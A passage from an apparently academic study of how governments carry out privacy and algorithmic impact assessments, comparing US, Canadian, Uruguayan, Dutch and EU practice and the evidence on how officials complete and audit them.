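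The advice only partly applies to the public sector. A sales office that copies a practice can check whether its sales improve, but an agency that copies an assessment cannot easily tell whether fewer people come to harm, so it might repeat a useless step for years. Agencies also need to make some changes right away, for example where local contracts give officials no right to test a supplier's software.

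### One law, one technology, two assessments

Two US federal departments carried out the same privacy duty differently. The E-Government Act of 2002 requires federal agencies to complete a privacy impact assessment before they develop or buy information technology that handles identifiable personal information. In its guidance, OMB told agencies to identify the threats to privacy, discuss alternatives and ways to reduce the risks, explain the final design and report what they had decided as a result of the assessment. *Privacy Decisionmaking in Administrative Agencies* (Bamberger and Mulligan, 2008) examines how the Department of State and the Department of Homeland Security did this when both planned to put radio-frequency identification (RFID) chips, which a device can read without contact, into travel documents.

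The State Department wanted to put an RFID chip in every new American passport, holding a digital photograph and the details printed on the data page. Its published assessment was seven paragraphs long and did not mention RFID, its risks or any alternative. Yet as early as January 2003, internal department documents had recorded concerns about "skimming", in which a stranger reads the chip without the holder's knowledge. The department did not order tests for skimming until February 2005, several months after it completed the assessment. That same month, it published a proposed rule rejecting encryption, arguing that the chip held only what anyone could see on the data page. But a stranger could have read the chip without opening the passport.

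After criticism of the plan, the department added shielding material to the cover, a code to lock the data, and encryption. The programme started a year late. The department added these protections after the assessment and never considered whether a radio chip was the right choice.

Under its US-VISIT programme, Homeland Security planned to put RFID tags in the arrival and departure forms of foreign visitors at land borders. It published two assessments, of eight and thirty-three pages, which described the system's architecture and data flows and charted the threats and countermeasures. Its chief privacy officer met privacy and immigration groups, whose concerns influenced later assessments and the design. Some critics objected to the timing and conclusions, but the Center for Democracy & Technology, an advocacy group, recommended the work as a model for other security systems. The department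 could have skipped the assessment under OMB's guidance because the personal information belonged to foreigners.

Bamberger and Mulligan attribute the difference to three things that Homeland Security had and the State Department lacked. One was a privacy officer with status and independence. Congress created the position, and its first holder, Nuala O'Connor Kelly, reported directly to the department's head, Tom Ridge, and belonged to the senior leadership team. Kelly kept the department and the White House from editing the privacy assessments. At the State Department, an assistant secretary for administration was responsible for privacy along with other duties, and the civil servants who handled compliance had much less authority.

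Kelly also hired lawyers, technologists and people with experience in government and business, and placed privacy staff in the operating divisions as well as in the central office. US-VISIT had its own privacy officer. The third factor was an outside committee of privacy and security experts, which Kelly persuaded Ridge to set up in 2004. It met every quarter, and officials from across the department had to explain their projects to it. Bamberger and Mulligan cite psychological research in which people were more likely to anticipate objections when they had to justify themselves to an audience whose views they did not know.

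These factors fit the theory of routines well. Kelly changed who took part in an assessment and what they thought it was for, while the legal requirement stayed the same. The idea of a truce suggests another reason Kelly succeeded. Homeland Security was a new department formed from older agencies, and Bamberger and Mulligan note that its privacy office developed while the department was still negotiating its routines and working relationships. At the State Department, a privacy officer who wanted the same influence would have had to take it from someone who already held it.

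Bamberger and Mulligan acknowledge the comparison's limits by calling their analysis preliminary. It covers one programme in each department, and all three factors were present in one and absent in the other, so it cannot show which mattered most. Kelly contributed to all three factors and was also one of the people Bamberger and Mulligan interviewed. The technology also differed slightly. Homeland Security's tag held only a number that linked to a database, so its design was less embarrassing for staff to describe.

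Homeland Security as a whole lacked a complete and current assessment for 76 percent of the systems that needed one, according to figures that agencies reported to OMB for 2006. The State Department reported assessments for 151 percent of its systems, an impossible figure that resulted from a difference in terminology. An outsider who only counted completed documents would have ranked the State Department far ahead.

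The arrangement at Homeland Security also proved fragile. After Kelly resigned, the post was vacant for ten months. Ridge's successor, Michael Chertoff, set up a central policy office that took authority from the privacy office, and the next privacy officer had little experience of privacy policy beyond official notices and requests for records. EPIC, a group that campaigns for better privacy assessments, later named the department among several agencies that had failed to complete required assessments. Other agencies also commonly struggle to connect privacy staff with the rest of the organisation. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits agencies for Congress, has made 62 recommendations on agencies' privacy programmes, including better coordination with their other functions.

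The effect of the better assessments is harder to establish. Homeland Security abandoned the RFID tags in 2007. Its stated reason was that they could not serve their main purpose, which was to confirm that the visitors who left were the same people who had arrived. Bamberger and Mulligan believe that the assessments, along with scrutiny from the committee, Congress and the public, did much to bring about the decision. But the department might have dropped the tags after the failed tests anyway.

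### What routines add to isomorphism

Coercive pressure explains why both departments published privacy assessments, since Congress required them, but not why one wrote seven paragraphs and the other forty-one pages. An organisation theorist could describe the State Department's assessment as decoupling, but that term only names the gap between formal policy and practice. Researchers who study routines ask what habits produced the gap, who wrote the assessment, what they thought it was for, whether the design was already fixed, and who could object.

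The pressures that lead organisations to adopt a procedure can also affect how they carry it out. Bamberger and Mulligan cite DiMaggio and Powell to explain part of Homeland Security's success. Kelly's staff were active in a professional association and brought its standards of detailed risk analysis with them, so the normative pressure came through people who had done similar work elsewhere. A government that copies a form without hiring such people doesn't gain their experience.

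Outside pressure can make agencies follow a procedure they have resisted. Congress roughly modelled privacy assessments on the environmental impact statements it had required since the National Environmental Policy Act of 1969. The drafters of that Act seem to have assumed that agencies would comply without outside enforcement, but many resisted. Then a White House council issued increasingly detailed guidelines, and courts issued costly injunctions that stopped projects with inadequate statements. Agencies changed how they worked, and many observers now credit the Act with making environmental concerns part of government decisions, though some critics disagree. Privacy assessments had no such support when Bamberger and Mulligan wrote. Nobody had challenged one in court, and OMB had left privacy to a policy analyst with limited authority.

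The theory of routines can be tested, although a sceptic could object that any result seems to confirm it, since every performance of a routine can differ from the last. The theory predicts that work should change when an office changes who takes part in an assessment, or gives a reviewer the power to stop a launch, even if the form stays the same. If a government rewrites only the form and leaves the people, timing and authority alone, the answers may get longer, but decisions should change little. If better questions regularly changed decisions in offices that had altered nothing else, the theory would be wrong about the limits of documents, and governments would have a good reason to keep improving their forms.

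## How did algorithmic impact assessments spread between governments?

When governments began to assess algorithms in the late 2010s, American agencies had been writing environmental impact statements for almost fifty years. These statements predict a plan's effects before an agency commits to it. By then, governments had extended this method to databases, through privacy impact assessments, and to draft laws, through regulatory impact assessments.

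In 2018 two proposals extended the method to algorithms, for different readers. The AI Now Institute (2023), an American research organisation that first published its framework in 2018, wanted to help affected communities check what agencies claimed about a system and decide where, or whether, its use was acceptable. Corriveau, a lawyer at Canada's Treasury Board, was more concerned with public trust in government. *The Government of Canada's Algorithmic Impact Assessment* cites a poll in which only 30 percent of Canadians accepted the use of algorithms to decide who gets government support such as employment insurance. The shared name and year don't show that either proposal influenced the other.

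Canada built its tool for the officials who run the systems.

### Canada's questionnaire and score

The directive requiring the assessment took effect on 1 April 2019, and the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat gave departments a year to comply. The current questionnaire covers six risk areas and two mitigation areas.

| Area | Questions | Maximum points | Subjects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Project | 10 | 22 | Reasons for automating, vulnerable clients, need for new legal authority |
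| System | 9 | 17 | Capabilities, developer, accountability within the department |
| Algorithm | 9 | 15 | Ability to explain outputs, learning during use, use of protected characteristics |
| Decision | 1 | 8 | Type of decision the system makes or supports |
| Impact | 20 | 52 | Effects on rights, health, economic interests and the environment, and how long they last |
| Data | 16 | 55 | Personal information, security classification, steps against bias |
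| Mitigation: consultation | 4 | 10 | Who took part, at what stage, and what concerns they raised |
| Mitigation: other measures | 37 | 67 | Data quality, procedural fairness, privacy |

The algorithm accounts for only 15 of the 169 risk points, while impact and data account for 107. A simple set of rules that can cut off someone's income may therefore score higher than a complicated model that sorts letters. This fits the directive's purpose, since Bitar, Hall and Deshaies explain in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that the government wanted to regulate a type of decision regardless of the technology behind it.

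A system is at Level I if its score is at most 25 percent of the maximum, Level II from 26 percent, Level III from 51 percent and Level IV from 76 percent. In the 2023 text of the directive, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat sets different duties for each level. At Level I, the department must publish a general explanation of common decisions, but it needs no outside review and does not have to tell people that it uses an automated system. At Level II, it must consult at least one qualified expert or publish the system's specifications in a peer-reviewed journal. It must also give the public plain-language notice and explain refusals to the people concerned. From Level III upwards, a human must make the final decision, and employees must complete training courses. A Level IV system needs the approval of the Treasury Board, a committee of ministers, and review by at least two experts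 unless the department chooses journal publication instead.

The 15 percent deduction for reaching 80 percent of the mitigation points moved the fraud score from Level III to Level II, but it can also remove some of the duties that begin at Level II. For example, a department might want software to approve small grants for home repairs. The system scores 46 risk points, or 27 percent of the maximum, which puts it just inside Level II. It has 61 mitigation points, or 79 percent of the maximum, so it narrowly misses the deduction, and the department must arrange a review and notify applicants. One more mitigation point would cut the risk score to 39.1, or 23 percent of the maximum, and move the system to Level I, where neither duty applies. The extra point might reflect a real safeguard, but that safeguard would probably be less valuable than an independent reviewer.

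Under the formula on the current tool page, the deduction can move any system with a risk score of roughly 44 to 49, 87 to 99 or 129 to 149 points down a level. In the highest of these ranges, this means the head of the department decides whether to launch the system, instead of ministers. A department can earn the deduction without consulting anyone, because it needs 62 mitigation points and can get up to 67 from the questions on other measures.

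People disagree about whether to use a score. Dawn Hall, who works on the tool at the Secretariat, defends it as a way to match the strictness of the requirements to the risk. Kaye reports this defence in *How Canada’s Algorithmic Impact Assessment Process and Algorithm Has Evolved*, but warns that incorrect or misinterpreted scores can create risks too. Both points apply to the grant software. Without a score, the department would have to argue about which duties applied, but the score makes 61 and 62 points look like different degrees of danger.

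The questionnaire has also grown. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment (Archived)*, an early version, had around 57 questions. A later version from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had 85, and the current one has 106. Bitar and colleagues recommended asking departments why they wanted to automate a decision, and the questionnaire now includes that question. Kaye describes new questions on personal and de-identified data, and a 2023 update that required agencies to evaluate effects on particular groups. Officials abroad who copied an early version would have missed the later additions unless they followed Canada's revisions.

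### What Uruguay took from Canada

Canada made its algorithmic impact assessment easy to copy. The Government of Canada offers the online questionnaire, *Algorithmic Impact Assessment*, to people outside the government under the MIT License, a permissive software licence, and asks for attribution. Its project notes, *aia-eia-js*, direct programmers to a single file that contains the questions and answers, so a translator can change the wording without rewriting the program. International organisations have also advertised the tool. OECD OPSI's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* (2019) lists it as a resource that others can "remix", and the Inter-American Development Bank's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment* links to the code. These listings don't show whether anyone has adopted the tool.

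Uruguay adopted the software, at least formally. Its digital government agency, Agesic, recorded the program on a registration form for a code repository, *Formulario para nueva solución* (2021). The form lists the program as "AIA-uruguay", created in 2019 and developed by the Government of Canada, and describes Uruguay's changes as mainly translation into Spanish. Agesic kept the survey, the weighting and the final results. The field for time in production contains only a dash, so the form is no evidence that a Uruguayan agency ever used the program to assess a real system.

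The dates suggest that Uruguay did not learn from Canada's results, in the sense used by researchers on policy diffusion. Canadian departments did not have to comply until April 2020, so in 2019 there was little experience to learn from. The working group behind Uruguay's AI strategy did study the working processes and documents of Canada and Italy, which Agesic called pioneers. This is careful imitation of the kind Japan practised in the nineteenth century. Agesic may also have judged the questions sensible on their own merits, without evidence from Canada.

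In October 2020 the agency produced a shorter document for project managers, Agesic's *Preguntas para la evaluación del Estudio de Impacto Algorítmico (EIA)* (2020). It has a brief project description and then 48 questions, in sections that follow much the same order as Canada's, from the system, algorithm and decision to impact, data and mitigation. The document does not name Canada, but the OECD reports the connection, and the wording of one question also points to it. Translated literally, the question is whether the team will carry out "a gender-based analysis in addition to the data", which is odd in Spanish too. Gender-based Analysis Plus is the Canadian government's method for examining how a policy affects people of different genders, ages and backgrounds, and a translator could easily have misread "Plus" as an ordinary word meaning "in addition to".

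Agesic left out the points, the impact levels and the duties that depend on them. It also asked teams to rate the severity of effects only on health and well-being, while Canada also covers rights, economic interests and the environment. This omission is serious for the hypothetical benefits agency, because the main harm from its fraud score is lost income. Agesic added a suggestion that all participants meet to discuss the results. The meeting matters more than it would in Canada, because a Uruguayan team's "no" to the question about testing data for bias has no consequences unless someone raises it at the meeting.

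The legal duty did not travel with the questions. Agesic offers its guide as a model, so a project manager may ignore it.

### A Dutch assessment without a score

The Netherlands has an assessment, known as IAMA in Dutch and FRAIA in English, that is built around a discussion. Utrecht University wrote it for the interior ministry in 2021 and revised it in February 2026. The second version, *Impact Assessment Mensenrechten en Algoritmes* (Gerards, Muis and colleagues, 2026), recommends that four to seven people meet in person with a facilitator. The team must include a project leader, a data scientist and a lawyer. The document suggests two two-hour sessions, a break for the lawyer's research and a final hour, and warns against scheduling the meetings just before a delivery deadline.

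The discussion has five parts: why the agency wants the algorithm, what it consists of, how staff will use it, which human rights it affects, and what the team advises. The fourth part differs most from Canada's approach. For the fraud score, the team would brainstorm which rights might be at stake, then narrow the list to those the system would realistically affect. The lawyer would check whether the focus on single parents could be indirect discrimination under equal treatment law, since most single parents are women. If legislation and case law settled the matter, the team could go straight to its conclusion.

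If they do not, the team judges how serious the infringement is, based on how important the right is and how far the system restricts it. A serious infringement is acceptable only if the algorithm is likely to be very effective and no alternative would do less harm. A slight one is acceptable if the algorithm brings even a modest improvement. If the team finds the algorithm unreasonable by this test, it has to stop and rethink the design. Otherwise it weighs all the interests and advises whether to use the system and on what conditions. An official or politician then decides on these points and on whether to accept the remaining risks.

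Gerards and colleagues admit that nobody can weigh these interests entirely rationally, because there is no objective way to compare cost savings with privacy. Canada's scoring system has the same difficulty, but it is hidden in the number of points for each answer, which the Secretariat fixes in advance. A Dutch team has to make the comparison itself and write down its reasons. However, two Dutch teams could reach opposite conclusions about identical systems, and a weak discussion would not trigger an outside review the way a Level II score does in Canada.

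According to Digital Government's *IAMA updated to reflect practice and regulations* (2026), the Dutch government revised the assessment to reflect the law, simplified it in response to users' feedback, and moved explanations into a separate guidance document. Some questions still suit older systems better than generative AI. Gerards and colleagues acknowledge that when an agency uses generative AI from an outside supplier, its staff usually cannot find out what data the supplier trained the model on or what biases it has. A general-purpose model also lacks the clear purpose the assessment needs.

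### Assessments required by law or central order

The revision also anticipated a duty in EU law. Under Article 27 of the Artificial Intelligence Act, public bodies, private providers of public services and certain financial companies must assess the effects on fundamental rights before they first use most kinds of stand-alone high-risk AI system. The text, in RGPD's *Fundamental rights impact assessment for high-risk AI systems*, requires them to describe how they will use the system, for how long and how often, who is likely to be affected, the specific risks of harm, the human oversight, and what they will do if harm occurs, including how people can complain. They must notify the national market surveillance authority of the results, but the article does not require its approval.

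Users of the same system can therefore have different duties. *AI in the public sector*, by the Dutch legal consultancy ICTRecht, gives the example of software that screens job applicants. A public body that uses it must carry out the rights assessment, but a private company with no public task generally would not have to.

The duty was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but in June 2026 EU legislators postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, according to the Council of the EU's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). The Dutch had already marked the questions in their assessment that correspond to Article 27, so the approaching deadline changed the document long before anyone could enforce the duty.

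Article 27 also requires the AI Office, part of the European Commission, to develop a template for the assessment, including an automated tool. The office was still working on it after the June postponement, according to Aona AI's *AI Impact Assessment Template*, a software vendor's guide. According to ICTRecht, the assessment has no prescribed form, so Dutch agencies can use IAMA. But the Act requires them to submit the completed EU template with their notification. Once the template exists, an agency could hold the IAMA discussion and enter the conclusions in the EU form, but a busy agency might skip the discussion and complete only the form that the authority will see.

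The Act also lets an agency rely on an earlier assessment, or one by the system's provider, in similar cases, and reuse parts of a data protection assessment. This avoids repetition, but a provider's assessment for another country's agency could be accurate and still miss the fraud score's skew, which comes from this agency's own investigation records. Article 27 requires the agency to identify who is likely to be affected "in the specific context". This offers some protection if staff work out the answer afresh.

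In the United States, OMB's 2024 memorandum M-24-10 required federal agencies to conduct impact assessments. The next administration replaced it with M-25-21 in 2025. Langevin compares the two memoranda's requirements, and the most relevant ones appear below.

| | M-24-10 (2024) | M-25-21 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| **Systems covered** | AI that affects rights or safety | "High-impact" AI |
| **Assessment** | Intended use, risks and quality of the data | Also expected benefits, costs, a schedule for reassessment and a signature accepting the risk |
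| **Reviewer** | Chief AI Officer or an advisory board | Anyone in the agency who took no part in development |
| **Monitoring** | Continuous | Periodic, with frequency and depth left to the agency |
| **Public notice** | Required, in plain language | Agencies encouraged to consult users and the public |
| **Affected people** | Notification, human consideration, remedies and opt-outs | Remedies or appeals |

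The assessment survived a change to an administration that wanted faster adoption of AI and fewer central requirements. Meyer and Rowan might have expected this of a procedure that people had come to see as part of any responsible organisation. Officials may also have found the assessments useful, or found keeping them less trouble than abolishing them. However, Langevin describes a shift in emphasis from precaution and rights to a trade-off between benefits and risks.

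OMB requires American agencies to complete assessments and prescribes what they must contain, but it provides no common questionnaire and leaves agencies to develop their own procedures. The Department of Labor has a form that assigns each use of AI a risk category, while a small agency that supervises offenders was, according to its compliance plan, still working out its procedure. Uruguay has a single questionnaire, but completing it is optional.

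### Documented transfers and resemblances

Uruguay's software is the best-documented foreign transfer, because Agesic recorded its origin. The evidence that Uruguay's 2020 guide was also a transfer is less direct but still strong, because it combines the OECD's report, the order of the sections and the awkward question on gender. Bitar and colleagues suggest that Canada's influence went much further. They report that public bodies in other jurisdictions drew on the directive as best practice, but they don't name any there. They also worked on the directive, so they had some interest in its reputation.

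The evidence that Mexico borrowed from Canada is weaker. In November 2018, five months before Canada's directive took effect, the Mexican government published principles and a guide for analysing the impact of AI in federal agencies. Its aims included protecting privacy, reducing discrimination and letting people dispute decisions. Canadian officials were already discussing their proposal that year, so the two governments may have been in contact. But the OECD's *Principles and Impact Analysis Guide for the Development and Use of Systems* mentions no Canadian source, and two governments could easily choose those aims independently. The OECD classes Mexico's guide as self-regulation, so if Mexico did borrow from Canada, it did not adopt a binding duty.

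Kaye also finds similarities between Canada's process and tools from the government of Dubai and a university in Ghana. In all three, people assess their own systems and receive a score or rating, but Kaye does not claim that one tool came from another. The American and Dutch assessments cover some of the same subjects as Canada's. However, Langevin compares the 2025 American memorandum with its predecessor, and Digital Government credits the Dutch tool to Utrecht University and does not mention Canada.

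The link between EU law and the Dutch assessment is much clearer, because the revised document identifies the questions that match Article 27. The Dutch assessment provides a way to carry out a duty that EU law created.

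## What happens when officials carry out the assessments?

Officials have to fit impact assessments into projects that already have budgets, deadlines and supporters. In *An Institutional View Of Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (2021), the legal scholar Andrew Selbst wrote that assessments should make developers consider social harms while they can still change the design, and should leave a record that regulators and the public can learn from. Selbst expected organisations to frustrate the first purpose more easily than the second.

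The prediction rests partly on the sociologist Lauren Edelman's research into American employers, who responded to vague anti-discrimination law by setting up personnel offices, diversity posts and training. Judges came to accept these as evidence of compliance, even where the workplace was no fairer. Selbst wrote mainly about a possible law for private companies, which tend to turn a social duty into a question of costs and legal risk. Public agencies similarly turn it into a question about their main mission. In the hypothetical benefits agency, "Could this score harm single parents?" might become "Could complaints from single parents delay the fraud programme?"

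Learning requires less cooperation. If enough organisations explain their choices honestly, others can learn from them even if the rest write nothing useful. Selbst therefore preferred open questions, which let developers mention problems that no regulator had thought of. But vague duties are the easiest to reduce to a formality, so Selbst also wanted the law to set minimum results.

If Selbst is right, published assessments should teach outsiders something but seldom change a system unless people inside the agency want them to. To check this, we need to know how many systems agencies assess, who examines the answers, what outsiders learn from them and whether the design changes as a result.

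### Completed assessments in Canada

Canadian departments had published five assessments by 2022, three years after the directive took effect, according to Bitar and colleagues. *AI Governance on the Ground* (Kaye, 2024) reports 22 by August 2024, nearly half of them for systems at the immigration department. Scassa writes in *Canada's proposed AI Register* that assessments are meant to be on the government's open data portal, "and some are".

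The number of missing assessments is hard to estimate. *Bureaucratic Silences* (Das, Tessono and colleagues, 2026) analyses the federal AI register that Canada released in November 2025, which lists 409 systems. Twenty-two assessments would cover about 5 percent of them, but this is not a completion rate, because the register appeared fifteen months after Kaye's count and includes systems still in development. Many of the listed systems also play no part in decisions about individual people, and the directive does not cover systems that departments developed or bought before April 2020. However, the directive does cover simple rule-based software, which a department might not list as AI.

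Das and colleagues classify 86 percent of the registered systems as internal tools for efficiency, but we cannot assume that all of these fall outside the directive. An immigration officer's sorting tool has only internal users, yet it helps decide what happens to a visitor's application. Without a count of the systems that fall under the directive, outsiders cannot tell whether departments have neglected a few assessments or most of them.

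Bitar and colleagues offered several reasons for the low number in 2022. Few systems were new enough to fall under the directive, the pandemic had drawn staff away, and some departments may not have known about the duty. The wording also caused confusion because the directive then applied to systems that "recommend or make" a decision, which suggested that a tool with a smaller role was exempt. The Secretariat had meant to include even software that only recognises text in a client's documents. Selbst would expect organisations to use such an ambiguity to avoid work, though an official could also have misread the sentence in good faith. The government has since replaced "recommend" with "support".

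Departments have had little reason to fear punishment for getting the assessments wrong. The government's general compliance rules allow financial penalties for individuals in severe cases, but by 2022 the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat had taken no disciplinary action over the directive. It began a fourth review of the directive in autumn 2024. The *4th Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making Consultation Survey Questions* include the goal of increasing and verifying departments' compliance, which suggests that the Secretariat was not yet confident that departments were complying.

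A 2026 Government of Canada review of the directive's parent policy found a gap between the policy's intent and what departments did. Many of the people consulted considered the reporting requirements burdensome, and departments needed more help from the Secretariat. The parent policy covers all kinds of digital services, so these findings may not apply equally to impact assessments.

At first, the Secretariat had to review the directive every six months, but the amendments from the first review took more than 18 months to finalise. Bitar and colleagues describe their own team as almost always in "review mode", which left less time for outreach and guidance. They recommended a review every two years, which is now the practice.

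That lost time probably mattered. Benoit Deshaies, one of the officials in charge of the tool, told Kaye that departments tend to produce sounder assessments when they work with the Secretariat's team, which is optional. IT departments often ran the early assessments on their own, and Deshaies and a colleague, Dawn Hall, thought quality improved when lawyers and programme specialists joined in. This agrees with the research on routines, in which the people who take part matter more than the form's wording. But Deshaies and Hall were judging a process they help to run.

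### Who reviews the answers

The department that wants to launch a system also chooses the experts who review it. According to the Government of Canada's peer review guide, these experts may come from another public body, a university, a civil society group or a company. The guide advises departments to choose reviewers from outside the department and warns against two departments reviewing each other's work. Reviewers must disclose conflicts of interest, which can include being paid for the review. Within these rules, a department could still pick an expert it expects to be sympathetic.

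Reviewers should have access to the model where possible, but they don't necessarily reproduce its results. For the fraud score, a reviewer might confirm that the agency had tested for bias without learning that the test left out single parents. A specialist in benefits would be more likely to ask about single parents than a specialist in software. The guide recommends several experts at every level, and including people from affected groups where possible.

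In 2022 Bitar and colleagues found that departments did not have to publish anything about a peer review, and that the directive did not specify when the review should happen. The directive also set no deadline for publishing the impact assessment, so a department could wait until long after launch. Before a system goes into use, departments must now publish either the full peer review or a plain-language summary that they write in consultation with the reviewer. The guide only asks departments to consider publishing their response to the reviewer's report, so the public may learn that a reviewer had doubts about the data without learning what the department did about them.

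### What outsiders learned from the immigration assessments

The immigration department uses software to sort applications for temporary resident visas by risk, which affects how officers process them. It published its impact assessment and a peer review by the National Research Council, a federal research body. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares these documents with applicants' discussions on Reddit.

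The official documents emphasised transparency, procedural safeguards and limited effects. The applicants still could not tell how the department judged them, so they compared their cases to try to work out the criteria. Das and colleagues also argue that the assessment did not adequately capture the harm of waiting. Someone who misses a parent's funeral because a visa came too late is harmed even though the application succeeded.

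People who post on Reddit do not represent all applicants, and they may blame the wrong software. The department also uses Chinook, an Excel-based tool that summarises applications for officers, and lawyers have criticised refusals written with it as generic. Applicants who receive such refusals cannot easily tell which tool, if any, affected the decision. The comparison is therefore better evidence that the published documents did not help applicants than that the sorting software treated them unfairly.

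Kaye describes another assessment that was more useful to lawyers. The department published a Gender-based Analysis Plus report alongside its assessment of a tool for a youth work programme. The report helped immigration lawyers discover that travel history, medical requests and country of origin affected how the tool categorised applicants. Lawyers had asked for such reports before, with little success, and Will Tao, a lawyer who has criticised the assessment process, called the publication "unheard of".

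This supports Selbst's expectation that outsiders can learn from the record. It also supports the preference for open questions, because the lawyers learned most from a separate analysis attached to the form. Selbst had complained that many questions in Canada's form accept only a yes, a no or a menu choice. A reader who sees "yes" to using personal information cannot tell which information the department chose, or why. Neither the lawyers' experience nor the comparison with Reddit shows whether an assessment changed a system, since nobody followed the design from the first draft to the launch.

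### Two Dutch audits

The Netherlands Court of Audit, which audits central government, examined the systems themselves. In 2021 it developed a set of basic requirements because the government had none. It then checked nine algorithms against them and reported in 2022 that three met every requirement.

| Organisation | What the algorithm does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Central Office for Motor Vehicle Driver Testing | Helps decide who is medically fit to drive | Met all requirements |
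| Central Judicial Collection Agency | Matches traffic fines to vehicle registrations | Met all requirements |
| Benefits Intelligence Agency | Checks benefit payments for irregularities | Met all requirements |
| Police | Forecasts where and when incidents are likely | No check for bias |
| Directorate-General for Migration | Checks whether a foreign national is already registered | No agreement with its contractor on who was responsible for what |
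| National Office for Identity Data | Assesses the quality of passport photographs | Same gap with its contractor, no means of verifying the results, and no assessment of the effects on data protection |
| Netherlands Enterprise Agency | Helps decide which businesses get COVID-19 support | Weak general IT controls |
| Benefits department of the tax administration | Helps award housing benefit | Weak general IT controls |
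| Social Insurance Bank | Assesses applications for state pensions | Weak general IT controls |

An impact assessment might have exposed some of these faults. If the police had discussed how their forecasts could be biased, they would have had to admit that they did not check for bias. The passport office could not verify for itself that its algorithm judged photographs correctly, which the auditors warned could lead to discrimination. Its staff would have needed the contractor's help to answer even basic questions. The last three organisations in the table had a more ordinary problem. Like the other three that failed, they did not know which staff had access to the algorithm and its data. Officials could easily overlook this problem in a long discussion of fundamental rights.

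The minister responsible for digitisation promised to work with the organisations on the shortcomings. The responses of the police and the migration service particularly worried the auditors because they seemed to conflict with that promise. The auditors also warned that switching off algorithms has risks. When the Social Insurance Bank stopped using an algorithm to assess applications for personal care budgets, its staff had more manual work and received fewer warnings of possible misuse.

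The second audit covered far more systems in less depth. In October 2024 the Netherlands Court of Audit reported on 70 government organisations, which told it that they were using or had used 433 AI systems. For more than half of their systems, they said they had not weighed opportunities against risks. For 35 percent of the systems in use, they did not know whether the systems were meeting expectations, in some cases because nobody had set goals beforehand.

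The mix of systems makes these numbers less alarming. The 433 systems include 167 experiments, and about two-thirds served mainly to improve internal work, for example by turning speech into text. An agency doesn't need a lengthy discussion of fundamental rights for uses such as transcribing its own minutes.

However, the auditors found that organisations had an incentive to classify their systems as low risk. High-risk systems will have to meet additional conditions under EU law, and most of the systems were classified as "minimal risk". The incentive does not prove that anyone misclassified a system, but it makes the classifications less reassuring, especially where an agency never weighed the risks. For example, a fraud team that called its score an internal sorting tool would avoid the assessment that might show the label was wrong.

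The organisations had also terminated 141 systems, but this is weak evidence that they reject risky ones. They reported that 82 of these systems had performed as well as expected or better, and one reason for ending such systems was a lack of capacity to develop them further.

The two audits do not show a trend, because one tested nine selected algorithms and the other asked organisations about all their AI systems. Since the second audit, the Dutch government has revised its rights assessment, and EU legislators have postponed the duty to carry one out. Neither change shows whether more agencies now weigh the risks, and the auditors would have to ask the same organisations again to find out.

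### Fifteen assessments with a guide in the room

In 2023 Utrecht University, which wrote the Dutch rights assessment, and the National ICT Guild, a group of government IT specialists, led a series of trials for the interior ministry. *FRAIA in action* (Straatman, Muis and colleagues, 2024) describes fifteen of them, one still unfinished. Eight took place in municipalities, and the others involved organisations such as the tax administration, the military police and two provinces. Some teams discussed an algorithm they had not yet built, while others discussed one already in use.

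The organisers had planned to work only with municipalities, but too few applied. Even after they invited other public bodies, they struggled to fill the places. Some organisations had a suitable algorithm but no internal support for reviewing it, and others were short of staff. Most of the people who volunteered their organisations were advisers or managers in privacy, ethics, data or IT. The trials therefore left out many of the offices where an assessment would meet the most resistance.

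The standard format took five hours, usually spread over three days, plus half an hour each for preparation and evaluation. Between three and twenty people attended each session, so the discussions alone could take 15 to 100 hours of staff time. Five hours was ample in many cases, but too short when a team still had design choices to make or disagreed about them. Participants often had trouble finding a date when everyone could attend.

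Group size affected the discussion. In some large groups, a few people did the talking while others did not know why they were there. Some organisations invited only the staff who could answer the questions, and then nobody challenged the answers. The benefits agency could make the same mistake by inviting the data scientist and the project manager but not the lawyer who handles appeals.

Participants who had doubted the assessment's value were "always positively surprised". They heard how colleagues had made decisions during development, and when an outside developer attended, they understood the algorithm better. Teams made a first assessment of the risks and listed actions for later. In some cases the algorithm infringed no fundamental right, but the discussion raised ethical objections serious enough for the team to take the case back to the people responsible. One participant said the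 assessment had revealed issues the organisation needed to act on, even beyond the project.

These are mostly changes in what people knew and planned to do. Straatman and colleagues removed details that would identify the organisations behind the comments, so readers cannot follow a single algorithm from discussion to launch. The two groups of facilitators disagreed about how much the sessions should achieve. The Guild's staff often wanted to look more closely at data quality or performance but had no time, whereas the university's staff thought the organisation should do that afterwards. A team discussing the fraud score could spend five hours agreeing that somebody should test the results for single parents, but those parents would benefit only if somebody ran the test and the agency acted on the result.

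Timing was another difficulty. One outside developer described a possible "catch-22" in which many questions can't be answered properly early in a project, but the design may be finished by the time they can. Canada handles this by making departments complete the form twice, though a department could still treat the second round as a quick update of the first.

Some participants also worried that colleagues would treat the assessment as a box to tick. They could not always tell when they had answered a question well enough, and some organisations required a completed assessment before they would use certain algorithms. A team in that position has a reason to write whatever will get it permission. Straatman and colleagues reply that the assessment is not a test that an algorithm can pass. A finding of disproportionate harm is a reason to revise or stop the project, but a favourable conclusion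 does not mean the project should go ahead.

That reply will not help much in an organisation where nobody has decided what the assessment is for. Some organisations had not considered this before the sessions. Straatman and colleagues advise them to settle who will receive the document and whether it will inform a decision to proceed and, if so, which decision and who makes it. Participants also wanted guidelines on what counts as a sufficient answer. Guidelines would make assessments more consistent, but they would also show a hurried team the minimum that would be accepted. Selbst's proposal to set minimum results would avoid some of this, because a requirement such as a maximum rate of false alarms for single parents is harder to satisfy with good prose than a request to describe the risks.

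The trials are weak evidence of what the assessment achieves by itself. The organisations volunteered, outside facilitators led every discussion, and there was no comparison group. The facilitators also collected the feedback, and Utrecht University offers training in the assessment. Perhaps any well-run five-hour meeting between lawyers, data scientists and managers would have produced similar insights. A better trial would give some teams the document and a facilitator, others only the document, and a third group an ordinary project meeting of the same length. The researchers could then check which algorithms changed before they went into use.

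### From guided trials to ordinary practice

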